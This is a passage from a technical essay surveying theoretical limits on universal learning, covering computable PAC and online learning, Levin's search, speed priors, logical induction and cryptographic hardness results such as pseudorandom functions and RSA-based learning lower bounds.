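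The bound still applies to the trained learner, because the short program and its fixed training data together make up a single predictor. Some computable sequence makes this predictor wrong at every step, and a program that generates the sequence can include a copy of the trained model. To learn every sequence up to a complexity of a billion bits, the learner would have to get about a billion bits of information from its training data. Data that a short program could generate would not help, because the trained learner would then have a short description too. A large quantity of information is not enough by itself, because the extra bits in Legg's construction are the number h, and there is no reason to expect ordinary text to reveal it.

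For the same reason, the theorem does little to explain why language models are complicated. A commenter on the earlier post suggests that they are complicated because the world is, and a capable system has to store facts such as the usual color of tires. Wyeth's main concern is safety. Some researchers hope to write an elegant algorithm for intelligence that people can understand, but he doubts that a short starting program would make a system safer if learning turns it into something that looks like noise.

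### Samples

A computable learner that learns from independent examples has an advantage over one that predicts sequences, because its future cases come from the same distribution as its examples. In Valiant's theorem, the number of examples that guarantees an error below ε with probability 1 − δ grows with the number of possible rules. There are infinitely many computable rules, so no fixed number of examples is enough for all of them. *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers* (Soloveichik, 2008) therefore lets the learner keep requesting examples until it is ready to answer.

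On these terms, a computable learner can learn every computable rule, whatever the distribution. It numbers all programs, including those that may run forever on some inputs, since no program can list only the ones that always halt. Program number i must then correctly label the first m(i) examples, where

m(i) = (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6)) / ε, rounded up.

Programs further down the list face more tests because each additional program is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. If program i errs on more than a fraction ε of cases, it passes its tests with probability at most 6δ/(π²i²), and these bounds add up to δ over the whole list. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first program needs 511 examples, the millionth needs 3,274, and program number 2¹⁰⁰ needs only 14,374.

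The learner evaluates the programs in parallel, because if it tested them one after another it would get stuck on the first one that never halts. Soloveichik takes this technique from Leonid Levin's universal search. The learner runs one step of the first program, then another step of the first and one of the second, and so on, adding a program each round. It discards any program that mislabels an example and outputs the first one that passes all its tests. The true rule is somewhere on the list and would pass, so the learner always stops.

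Putnam's argument does not apply here because the next case is not chosen to defeat the learner, the learner can wait for more data, and the program it outputs may be wrong, or even run forever, on a small fraction of cases.

But the learner may use far more examples than it needs. Suppose the true rule is program number 5, for which 833 examples would be enough, but this program takes a year to label each one. The learner can't tell a slow program from one that will never halt, so instead of only waiting, it starts testing programs further down the list, which require more examples. How many it requests depends on how slow program 5 is on the examples that come up, and hence on the distribution.

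An uncomputable learner with a halting oracle avoids this. It can skip any test that would run forever, so it can go through the programs in order. When the true rule is program i, it needs at most m(i) examples. This bound depends on the target but holds for every distribution.

Soloveichik proves that no computable learner has such a bound. For any computable learner, there is a single computable rule such that, for every number m, some distribution makes the learner request more than m examples with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − 2(δ + (1 − δ)ε). This limit is about 96% when ε and δ are both 1%.

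The proof starts with d inputs labelled by coin flips. A learner that stops after m examples has no information about the labels it hasn't seen, so it gets about half of them wrong, which is nearly half of all d labels if d is much larger than m. A learner that meets its accuracy guarantee must therefore usually request more than m examples, at least for some labelling of the d inputs. The bad rule divides its inputs into blocks, one for each choice of m, d, ε and δ. On each block, it simulates the learner with every possible labelling and adopts the labelling most likely to make the learner request more than m examples. A distribution confined to one block then makes the learner usually request more than that block's m examples. Moving the distribution to another block can raise m without changing the rule.

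This rule contains a copy of the learner, and its inputs are coded descriptions of the trap, so the theorem limits what anyone can guarantee but reveals little about ordinary problems. *On computability of pattern recognition problems* (Ryabko, 2005) shows that the difficulty remains even for rules whose inputs all have the same length. An uncomputable learner that picks the shortest program consistent with the examples needs a number of examples proportional to the length of the true rule. For a rule of 1,000 bits and an error of 5%, about 1.3 million are enough. For any computable learner, the number needed grows faster than every computable function of the rule's length, even if the learner can choose its own examples.

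Ryabko's proof uses a learner to compress data. If a computable learner could reconstruct a long table of labels from a small sample, one could store the table as the sample plus a few corrections. That would be a computable way to shorten every long string that a very short program can generate, and he proves that none exists. In both his setting and Soloveichik's, the extra examples are needed only because the learner must be computable, since an uncomputable learner can do without them.

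### Computable learners for narrower classes

A small class of rules may not remove these problems, because the classical guarantee for small classes allows the learner to be any mathematical function, computable or not. Classical theory measures the size of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its rules can give every possible combination of labels. The rules that assign 1 to every number below some threshold and 0 to the rest have VC dimension 1, because none of them can assign 0 to a smaller number and 1 to a larger one. A learner can reach any chosen accuracy and confidence, from a number of examples that depends only on those two targets, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. Choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the examples is then enough.

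*On Learnability with Computable Learners* (Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) requires the learner and the rules it outputs to be computable, and shows that a finite VC dimension is then no longer enough for learnability. In one of the paper's classes, rule i labels the number 2i with a 1, and also 2i + 1 if program i halts when run on its own number. All other labels are 0. No rule has more than two 1s, so the VC dimension is at most 2. But a learner that has to answer with a rule from the class would need to solve the halting problem. A learner that may answer with any rule that has at most two 1s avoids this difficulty.

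Enlarging the class in this way does not always help. Sterkenburg (2022), in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*, proves this for a class in which rule s labels x as 1 if program x halts on input x within s steps. As s grows, labels change only from 0 to 1, so the class has VC dimension 1, like the thresholds. A program can list all the rules, yet no computable learner can learn the class, even if it may output rules from outside the class.

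To see why, suppose there were such a learner. Simulating it on every possible labelling of a sufficiently large set of inputs would reveal a labelling that it learns badly from a small sample. No rule in the class can produce this labelling, because the learner does well on every labelling that the class can produce. This gives an algorithm that takes n inputs and returns a labelling that is impossible for the class. Now write n programs that have access to each other's numbers. Each runs the algorithm on all n numbers, then halts if the label for its own number is 1 and runs forever otherwise. Once enough steps have passed, some rule in the class gives the n numbers the same labelling that the algorithm returned, which is a contradiction.

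Success here means coming close to the best rule in the class, even when no rule fits the data. When the class has finite VC dimension and some rule is sure to fit, the learner can succeed by going through the list until it finds one that does, but this search never ends if no rule fits.

Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Find a witness or shatter*, show that Sterkenburg's argument identifies exactly what prevents computable learning. A class has a computable learner if and only if, for some k, a program can take any k + 1 inputs and return a labelling that no rule in the class produces. Equivalently, the class is part of a larger one that has finite VC dimension and for which a program can always find a rule with the fewest errors. They also show that some classes have a computable learner restricted to rules from the class, but the number of examples it needs grows faster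 than any computable function of the accuracy. A learner that may use rules from a suitable larger class needs only polynomially many.

All these examples involve an arbitrary numbering of programs or proofs. Akbari and Harrison-Trainor (2024), in *Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes*, argue that this is not a coincidence. They treat a class as natural if facts about it stay the same when every computer involved gets access to the same oracle. They prove that if a program can list a natural class and some learner can learn it, then the class has a computable learner. I take this as good evidence that the problem seldom arises for the small classes people use in practice. The theorem does not apply to the class of all computable rules, which has infinite VC dimension and which no program can list.

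*Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem* (2025) proves that every class a program can list has a computable learner, even if the class has infinite VC dimension and no rule fits the data, provided the number of examples may depend on the competing rule. Soloveichik's theorem shows how much is lost when no program can list the class.

### Mistakes

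Universality also leads to more mistakes when inputs arrive in any order, with no distribution behind them, and the learner must label each one before seeing the right answer. Suppose first that a single rule determines every answer. If the rules are numbered from 0 and the true one is number k, learning by enumeration makes at most k mistakes, because each mistake eliminates an earlier rule.

A program that must always answer, even when the data fit no rule, cannot search an endless list of rules before each answer. Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, has it consider only rules 0 to n after n answers. If the true rule is number k, the program can make up to k mistakes before considering it and up to k afterwards, so the limit is 2k. For a class that a program can list, computability therefore at most doubles the guaranteed limit on mistakes.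 If no computable list contains the whole class, any computable learner that always answers makes infinitely many mistakes on at least one rule in it, as in Bārzdiņš's theorem. The class of all computable rules has no such list. An uncomputable learner can make only finitely many mistakes on every rule in any countable class.

Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, study a harder game, in which an adversary gives the answers and may change rules along the way, as long as the answers so far always agree with some rule in the class. The learner succeeds if it makes finitely many mistakes on every sequence of answers the adversary can give. "Universal" in the title refers to this guarantee, and the class may be quite narrow.

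For example, a class might contain every rule that labels a finite number of inputs 1. If the rule is fixed, a learner can predict 0 for each new input and make only one mistake for each input labeled 1. No learner succeeds against an adversary who may switch rules, because any finite series of answers agrees with some rule in the class. The adversary can in effect follow any limit of rules in the class, even one outside the class.

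Such a limit may be uncomputable even when a program can list every rule in the class. Kalociński and Steifer use this to construct a class that some learner can learn in their sense but no program can. They start from a tree of bit strings, which is a set that contains every initial part of each of its strings. A program can decide which strings belong to the tree, and the tree has only countably many infinite paths, at least one of which is uncomputable. Logicians know of such trees. The class consists of the sequences formed by adding endless 0s to each string in the tree.

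The adversary can follow the uncomputable path forever, since each finite stretch of it agrees with some rule in the class. An uncomputable learner can handle this by going through a list of all the rules and all the infinite paths. If a program made only finitely many mistakes on the uncomputable path, whatever order the adversary chose for the inputs, then at some point its predictions for all inputs would match the path, because otherwise the adversary could keep picking inputs that it gets wrong. Running the program from that point would compute the path, which is impossible.

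The failure depends on the adversary's freedom to switch rules. If the adversary had to choose one rule from this class in advance, Lu's learner would make at most 2k mistakes. Kalociński and Steifer compare the adversary to a language model that generates text one token at a time, without fixing the sequence beforehand. They also say that classes of this kind can come from natural problems whose solutions are the infinite paths of a computable tree, whereas the examples in computable PAC learning are artificial.

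A class that a program can list has a computable learner if and only if some computable list contains all the class's limits as well as its rules. The same condition determines whether a randomized program can compete with the best rule when the adversary's answers need not agree with any rule in the class. Competing here means that the average number of mistakes per round beyond those of the best rule shrinks to zero.

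The situation is better for classes in which some learner can guarantee a single limit on mistakes for all sequences. Kalociński and Steifer report that if a program can list such a class, a computable learner can guarantee a limit too. For other classes, nobody has found an exact test of whether a computable learner can do this. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the best mistake limit that any learner can guarantee. *Effective Littlestone Dimension* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2024) tries a computable version of this dimension as a test and shows that a finite value is necessary for computable online learning, but even a value of 2 is not sufficient.

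## Competing only with predictors that run within a time limit

No program can list all the computable predictors, because no program can pick out the machines that always halt. A time limit removes this obstacle. A clock can stop each program after a set number of steps, such as n² for forecasting the n-th bit, and make the forecast 1/2 if the program hasn't answered. Even a program that would run forever then yields a predictor that always answers, so a list of all the clocked programs contains every predictor that meets the limit. To cover every polynomial limit at once, the list can pair each program with each polynomial.

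A mixture over such a list is computable, and the two-line bound applies to it unchanged. *From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post written at the AI company Goodfire, covers the case where all programs have the same length and the same memory and time limits. The learner's total expected loss is at most that of any program in the class plus the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. The data source need not meet the time limit, but if it doesn't, the learner does about as well as the best fast approximation to it, which may be poor. The post's author does not know why fast programs predict so much of the real world well.

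The choice of programming language matters more here than in Solomonoff induction. An interpreter still adds to a program's length, but it also uses time and memory, so a predictor that barely stays within the limit in one language may exceed it in another.

The time limit makes the learner computable but still far from practical. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, programs of 50 bits. Running each of them for a thousandth of a second to make a single forecast would take about 36,000 years.

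### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Levin found a way to search through programs without choosing a time limit in advance. His method solves problems whose answers are easy to check. Given a function g that is quick to compute and a value x, it looks for a y such that g(y) = x. Factoring is an example, because anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version of the search that works in phases. In phase i, the search runs each program of length ℓ < i bits for 2^(i−ℓ) steps and checks anything it outputs. A program gets half as much time as one that is one bit shorter. If no program is the beginning of another, the fractions 2^(−ℓ) add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps. Each phase allows twice as much time as the one before.

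Suppose some program of ℓ bits finds and checks the answer in t steps. It succeeds in the first phase i for which 2^(i−ℓ) ≥ t, because that phase gives it enough steps to finish. All the phases up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps in total. For a 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, the search succeeds by phase 20, after about two million steps. Nobody has to know ℓ, t or which program will succeed beforehand.

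Ignoring the small constant, the search takes 2^ℓ times as long as the best program, where ℓ is that program's length in bits. If a 50-bit program solves the problem in one second, the search takes 1.1 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 36 million years. Dividing the work among a million computers reduces this to 36 years, but if the program is ten bits longer, the search takes 1,024 times as long.

The factor 2^ℓ does not grow with the size of the problem. If the best program takes n² steps on inputs of size n, the search also takes n² steps, up to a constant factor. Theoretical computer science usually ignores constant factors, and by that standard Levin's search is as fast as possible.

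Hutter gives an algorithm that replaces the factor 2^ℓ with 5. It spends a tenth of its time searching through mathematical proofs for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit. But finding the proof adds a fixed number of steps that is exponential in the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the bound on these steps is above 10³⁰⁰. Hutter warns that notation that hides such constants can be "severely misleading".

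### How experience shortens the program

The factor 2^ℓ depends on the program's length in the language the search uses, and that language can change with experience. Solomonoff pointed out that someone who has solved many problems can describe a new solution briefly by referring to parts of old ones. Suppose 30 of a program's 50 bits encode a routine that earlier problems also needed, and the program can now call that routine from a library using almost no bits. The program shrinks to about 20 bits, and the search time falls from 36 million years to 12 days.

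Achille and Soatto (2025) turn this into a theorem in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. The logarithm of the largest speed-up that past data can give equals the algorithmic mutual information between the data and the solution, which is the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's shortest description. In the example, the data shorten it by 30 bits, which allows a speed-up of about a billion. A solver that can check its answers will eventually find a correct one without learning anything, so experience makes it faster but not more accurate.

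They also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the tasks. If a 20-bit program generates all the tasks, experience can speed up the search by a factor of at most about a million. Experience saves little time when the process is simple because a search from scratch already finds short programs quickly. Achille and Soatto infer that the source of human text must be extremely complex from the steady gains language models make with more data.

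The theorem compares search times before and after training, so it does not include the time spent on training. It also gives the maximum reduction in search time that any use of the data could achieve. Because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, no general procedure can achieve all of this reduction or measure how much remains.

### A learner with the best asymptotic rate

Levin's search relies on checking answers, but a learner can't check in this way whether a prediction rule will work on future cases. If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, however, the learner can estimate the rule's error from held-out examples. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, uses this to adapt Levin's search to learning.

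His learner receives n labelled examples and a time limit T(n), such as n². It treats each of the first log n Turing machines on a list as a learning algorithm and runs each on 99% of the examples for at most T(n) steps. It then tests the resulting prediction rules on the remaining 1% and outputs the one with the fewest errors. Since it runs only log n machines, its running time is at most T(n) times a power of log n.

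On average, the error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best of the log n machines, trained on 0.99n examples, by at most

10√2 × √((log log n + log 2)/n).

With a million examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. If a rival learning algorithm runs within the time limit and its error on some distribution shrinks like C/n^α, with α below 1/2, then Nakkiran's learner has an error of at most about 1.01 × C/n^α on that distribution once n is large enough. Its error therefore shrinks at least as fast as that of any such rival, whatever the distribution.

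This result is consistent with the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learner does badly on some distribution. In those theorems, the bad distribution can depend on the number of examples, n. Nakkiran instead fixes the distribution and the rival before letting n grow, so for every n there may still be a distribution on which his learner fails.

The required number of examples, n, depends on the rival's place on the list. The learner does not run machine number k until n exceeds eᵏ. With 10⁸⁰ examples, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, it runs 184 machines, fewer than there are bit strings of up to seven bits. A 50-bit rival is around number 10¹⁵ on the list, and the number of examples needed to reach it has hundreds of trillions of digits. Nakkiran points out that the learner will eventually match a fine-tuned copy of the language model GPT-3, or any method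 that someone may publish in 2035. He also calls the learner "far from practical" and says that it abuses the phrase "large enough n".

The main obstacle is computing time rather than data. If the learner tried all 2⁵⁰ programs of 50 bits from the start, the same calculation would limit its extra error to about 8.4 percentage points with a million examples, but it would have to run about 10¹⁵ learning algorithms. Trying only log n machines keeps the slowdown small by postponing nearly all the work to sample sizes that nobody will reach. Nakkiran concludes that optimal asymptotic rates are too easy to obtain to measure progress in learning.

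### Why the learner needs more time than its competitors

All these methods take longer than the programs they compete with. For predicting sequences, this is unavoidable, because Putnam's construction also works within a time limit. Suppose a predictor takes n² steps to forecast the n-th bit. Generating its bad sequence requires running the predictor for every bit, so the first n bits take about n³ steps. Any other polynomial in place of n² also gives a bad sequence that takes polynomial time to generate, so no polynomial-time predictor can learn every sequence that can be generated in polynomial time.

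A predictor can run faster if it competes only with programs that meet one fixed polynomial time limit. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes such a predictor, which Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. It runs in polynomial time and learns every source whose probabilities a program can calculate within the chosen limit, as long as the number of program bits in use grows only logarithmically with the length of the data, n. That condition avoids the usual exponential running time because there are only n programs of log₂ n bits. But the predictor can't learn sources that need a higher polynomial, and someone has to choose the polynomial in advance.

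A constant factor of extra time is not enough either. Suppose a learner spends 3 × 2ⁿ steps on the n-th bit, and let g(n) be the number of times that 2 divides n, so that g(16) is 4. Suppose also that the n-th bit of the data takes 2ⁿ × g(n) steps to compute and looks like a coin toss to any program with less time, as a pseudorandom bit would. The learner can do no better than guess when n is a multiple of 16. A rival that spends 4 × 2ⁿ steps can also compute the bits for which g(n) is exactly 4, which are one in every 32. It gains one bit of log loss on each, so it is 100 bits ahead after 3,200 symbols, and its lead grows without bound. Both programs are in the class O(2ⁿ), and the same argument applies to any learner in the class, so no member keeps its regret bounded against all the others.

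However, the learner's running time only has to grow slightly faster than its rivals'. It can add clocked programs to its mixture one at a time, at longer and longer intervals, and gradually raise the constant in their time limits. Every rival in the class eventually enters the mixture, and the usual bound applies from then on. The regret against each rival is finite, but it includes everything the learner lost before that rival entered, as with Nakkiran's learner.

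### The cost of combining many predictors

A mixture of N predictors has a regret of at most log₂ N bits, which is only 50 bits when N is 2⁵⁰. Most of the computation goes into running all N predictors. A faster way to find the good ones might avoid most of that work, and *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) analyzes how much computation this could save.

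In Hazan and Koren's setting, a learner chooses one of N experts to follow in each round, possibly at random. An adversary then assigns every expert a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's average regret is its expected loss per round minus that of the expert with the lowest total loss. The standard method keeps a weight for each expert and takes total time proportional to N, apart from logarithmic factors, to bring the average regret below a fixed target. They add an optimization oracle, which takes any weighted list of the adversary's moves and, in a single step, returns the expert with the lowest loss on that list.

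They prove that even with this oracle, no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below 1/2 in total time much less than √N, again apart from logarithmic factors. They also give an algorithm that matches this bound. It picks somewhat more than √N experts at random, which almost certainly include one of the last √N experts to take the lead. Until that expert leads for the last time, the algorithm competes with the random group. After that, at most √N different experts lead, so it can keep track of the recent leaders instead.

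Ignoring other factors, the total time for 2⁵⁰ experts drops from around 10¹⁵ to around 34 million, but for 2¹⁰⁰ experts it is still around 10¹⁵. By contrast, a learner given independent examples can query the oracle for the rule with the fewest errors on a sample, and the number of examples it needs grows only with log N.

The oracle is a generous assumption when the experts are programs, since finding the best program for some data is most of the difficulty. But the lower bound applies only to learners whose sole information about the experts comes from the oracles. If the losses have a helpful structure, such as being linear or convex, a learner's total time can often be only a power of log N. The theorem therefore shows that a good search method is not enough by itself, and that a faster learner would have to use something about how the programs work. It does not prove that competing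 with all short, fast programs takes exponential time.

### Charging for time in the prior

A time limit excludes programs that exceed it and treats all others alike. In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a gentler rule, the speed prior, which lowers a program's weight as its running time increases. It builds on a measure of Levin's that adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the time adds as much to the total as one more bit of code. A 50-bit program that runs for a million steps has a total of about 70. This total also determines the phase in which Levin's search finishes running the program.

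Filan and colleagues study Schmidhuber's prior along with a variant of their own, which they define as

S(x) = the sum, over all programs p that output x, of 2^(−length of p) / (steps p takes to output x).

This formula would give Solomonoff's prior if it didn't divide by time. Because of the division, all the strings that take more than a billion steps to compute have a combined probability of at most one in a billion. Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the same formula with the length of p doubled.

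If a program of ℓ bits generates a sequence in n² steps, the variant's total loss on the first n bits is at most ℓ + 2 log₂ n. For a 50-bit program, this bound is 90 bits after a million symbols and 110 after a billion, whereas Solomonoff's bound stays at 50. The variant's bound grows without limit, but the extra loss is small, and nobody has to choose a polynomial time limit in advance.

Filan and colleagues prove that their variant of Schmidhuber's prior learns any source, including one that involves chance, if a program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. Their proof does not carry over to Schmidhuber's prior because that prior counts program length twice, which in effect squares the probability of the data. For fair coin flips, the resulting bound grows in proportion to the amount of data and so guarantees nothing. It remained open whether Schmidhuber's prior can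 learn such sources.

Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's. Computing Schmidhuber's to a given relative precision takes exponential time in the length of the data, and the known method for the variant takes doubly exponential time. Neither can be computed in polynomial time in general, because both learn every sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, and no polynomial-time predictor can do that. Schmidhuber's prior can be computed in polynomial time on data that some program generates in polynomial time, but the bound on that time includes a factor of 2^(2ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. For a 50-bit program, this factor is about 10³⁰.

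Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of intelligent agents, considers both approaches in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She finds that limiting the resources of the programs in Solomonoff's prior, with the speed prior or otherwise, typically gives agents that are computable but still intractable.

### Logical induction

Time limits also matter for a learner that is uncertain about mathematics. The billionth digit of π is fixed, but someone who has not had time to calculate it can reasonably give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%. Ordinary probability theory rules out this kind of doubt, because it requires every logical consequence of a statement with probability 1 to have probability 1 too. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable process that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a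 formal language and revises them day by day, while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A trader is a betting strategy that a program can write out for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems proved so far. A process that assigns probabilities is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

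This requirement implies, among other things, that the price of each statement must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy below 40 and sell above 60, making at least 20 cents each time at limited risk. The requirement also implies that if no polynomial-time strategy can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents as n grows, even though each such statement is either true or false.

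Like the mixtures above, the construction starts from a list of clocked programs. It lists all the traders by pairing every Turing machine with every polynomial time limit. Each trader is copied with a range of budgets, and any trade that could lose more than a copy's budget is scaled down. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars gets weight 2^(−k−b), and the weighted copies together form one firm. Each day, the construction finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. Such prices exist because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. No single trader can win without limit, because the firm would then win without limit too.

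Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and Kosoy makes four objections to it. First, it has no account of goals, so it guarantees good beliefs but not that an agent with those beliefs would do well in the world. Second, its guarantees hold only in the limit, without useful rates of convergence. Third, it is not designed to be computationally efficient. Fourth, it does not use what it has learned to improve how it learns. Kosoy adds that waiting for a fixed sequence of theorems is bound to be astronomically inefficient, and she would prefer an agent that chooses which computations to run.

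Guarantees that hold only in the limit, with no rate, are common in theoretical computer science, and they can establish that a goal is achievable before anyone knows how to achieve it quickly. No rate could cover every pattern anyway, because two patterns may agree for the first billion cases. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, or any other threshold below a dollar. Such a program could be used to determine which statements are provable, which no program can do.

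A mixture has a definite and often modest limit on its regret against each competitor, but the corresponding limit for logical induction is enormous. Because trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b) in the firm, the proof allows it to win on the order of 2^(k+b) dollars before the market stops it. For the fiftieth trader, even with a budget of one dollar, that is about two quadrillion dollars.

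Garrabrant and colleagues leave the running time of their algorithm unspecified, since it depends on how one lists the traders. But Putnam's argument shows that it cannot be polynomial. Some statements are true exactly when their own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. If the prices took only polynomial time to compute, a trader could calculate them in advance and work out which of these statements were true. It could buy the true ones for less than 50 cents and sell the false ones for at least 50, waiting for a theorem to settle each bet before making the next, and its winnings would grow forever.

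## How pseudorandom data defeats efficient universal learning

Putnam's construction doesn't rule out an efficient learner that has somewhat more time than the hypotheses it competes with. Modern cryptography suggests a stronger obstacle, a single fast program whose output no polynomial-time learner can learn to predict, even if the learner runs far longer than the program.

The program is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks like coin flips to every efficient test. A test is a program that reads a string and outputs yes or no. The generator is secure if every efficient test outputs yes almost equally often on the generator's output and on random bits. The difference must be negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of the length n. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator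 is secure exactly when no efficient program can predict its next bit noticeably more than half the time.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, since no known method for ordinary computers recovers the primes in polynomial time.

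### A 256-bit seed and a million bits of data

Suppose someone picks a 256-bit seed by tossing coins, and a generator stretches it to a million bits of data. The generator and the seed make a short, fast program that outputs the data. As a hypothesis, this program gives the data probability 1 and has no loss.

A learner that knows the generator and has unlimited time can mix the predictions of all 2²⁵⁶ seeds with equal weights. By the two-line bound, it loses at most 256 bits on the whole string. At first, about half the remaining seeds predict each value, so the learner loses about one bit per symbol. After 256 symbols or so, few seeds other than the true one still fit, and the learner soon predicts every symbol correctly. If the learner doesn't know the generator, its loss rises by about the length of the generator's code. If that code is 5,000 bits long, the total loss is about 5,256 bits,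 or 0.005 bits per symbol.

An efficient learner loses almost a million bits. The probabilities that a predictor gives to all million-bit strings add up to 1, so only a few strings can have a high probability. The predictor's total loss is 999,980 bits or less on fewer than one random string in a million. An efficient test can run the learner on a string and check whether the total loss is that low. Random strings almost never pass, so the output of a secure generator can't pass much more often. The learner therefore almost always saves less than 20 bits compared with the coin-flipper, and its regret against the program that contains the seed is nearly a million bits.

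For any one seed, an efficient learner with that seed built in would predict the generator's output perfectly. But there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, and no efficient learner does well on more than a negligible share of them. This is true even though the generator, unlike the program for Putnam's bad sequence, contains no copy of the learner.

This is consistent with time-limited mixtures eventually matching each of their rivals. Vovk's predictor, for example, uses only about n programs after n symbols, so it would need around 10⁷⁷ symbols to reach a typical 256-bit seed. Its regret is finite but far too large to be useful. A secure generator rules out a more practical learner, one that runs in polynomial time and whose regret against every efficient hypothesis is at most some fixed polynomial in that hypothesis's length. The formal argument lets the seed grow, with k bits of seed producing k³ or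 k¹⁰ bits of data, and the million-bit string is one case.

### Functions that no experiment can reveal

A sequence predictor has to take the data in the order they come, but Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, showed that choosing the data would not help. They began with a remark by Turing, who had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester that answered any sixteen-digit number with another. Turing defied anyone to predict from these replies how the program would answer untried numbers.

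Goldreich and colleagues build pseudorandom functions from any secure generator that turns k bits into 2k. The construction uses a binary tree with a k-bit seed at the top. The generator stretches the string at each node to 2k bits, of which the first k go to the left-hand node below and the rest to the right-hand node. The function's value on a k-bit input is the string reached at the bottom by going left for each 0 and right for each 1. When k is 256, the bottom level has 2²⁵⁶ strings, but computing any one of them takes only 256 runs of the generator.

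The proof compares this tree with one whose bottom entries are all truly random. It also uses intermediate trees, in which the random strings start at the second level, the third and so on. A test that could distinguish the first tree from the last would have to distinguish some neighbouring pair. Neighbouring trees differ only in whether the strings at one level came from the generator or from coin flips, so the test would break the generator.

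A learner can therefore fail even if it can ask for the function's value at any inputs it likes and then choose the new input it is tested on. Shown the true value and a random string in random order, it can't pick the true one noticeably more than half the time. Goldreich and colleagues compare this to physics, where one might expect to infer the laws of nature, at least approximately, if the laws are simple and one can choose the experiments. If one-way functions exist, those conditions are not enough, at least when "simple" means easy to calculate with a hidden key.

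*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) notes that Leslie Valiant's founding 1984 paper on the model cites pseudorandom functions as a class that is learnable from few examples but not in reasonable time. With a 256-bit seed there are 2²⁵⁶ functions, so by Valiant's formula about 18,200 examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence, but finding the function that fits them would take too long.

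Weakening the requirements on the learner hardly makes the problem easier. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, consider a learner that only has to succeed on average over randomly chosen functions and inputs, and only has to beat guessing by a small margin such as 1/n. Such a learner could be used to test whether an unknown function is pseudorandom or truly random, by giving it examples from the function and checking its prediction for a new input. If the function is truly random, the examples carry no information about the new value, so the prediction is right half the time. If the function is pseudorandom, the prediction would be right more often, which would reveal the difference.

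### An eavesdropper as a learner

Pseudorandom functions show that efficient learners can't learn all circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of logic gates that can carry out any efficient calculation on inputs of a fixed length. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) found much simpler rules that are still hard to learn. These rules come from public-key cryptography, where anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret can decrypt it.

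In a toy version of the RSA system, Alice publishes the number 55 and the instruction to cube a message and keep the remainder after dividing by 55. To send her a 7, Bob cubes it to get 343 and sends the remainder, 13. Alice knows that 55 is 5 × 11, and she uses these factors to work out the exponent 27. Raising 13 to the 27th power and taking the remainder gives back 7. In practice the published number has hundreds of digits, and nobody knows an efficient way to find Alice's exponent without its factors.

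Eve, who is listening in, can make as many examples of decryption as she likes. For example, she can encrypt 7 to get 13, then record that 13 decrypts to 7. If an efficient learner could learn the decryption rule from such examples, Eve could use it to read Alice's messages. So if the system is secure, no efficient learner can. Yet the rule is simple, since a small circuit with Alice's exponent built in can compute it. Learning to predict just the last bit of each message is no easier, because guessing that bit noticeably better than chance is as hard as decrypting the whole message.

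Raising a number to a large power normally takes a long series of multiplications. Kearns and Valiant remove most of this work by including the number's 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th powers, and so on, in the input. To raise 13 to the 27th power, you then only need to multiply its 1st, 2nd, 8th and 16th powers, because 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16. The learning problem remains as hard as before, because Eve could have calculated these powers herself. But the rule she has to learn is now simple enough to write as a Boolean formula of polynomial size.

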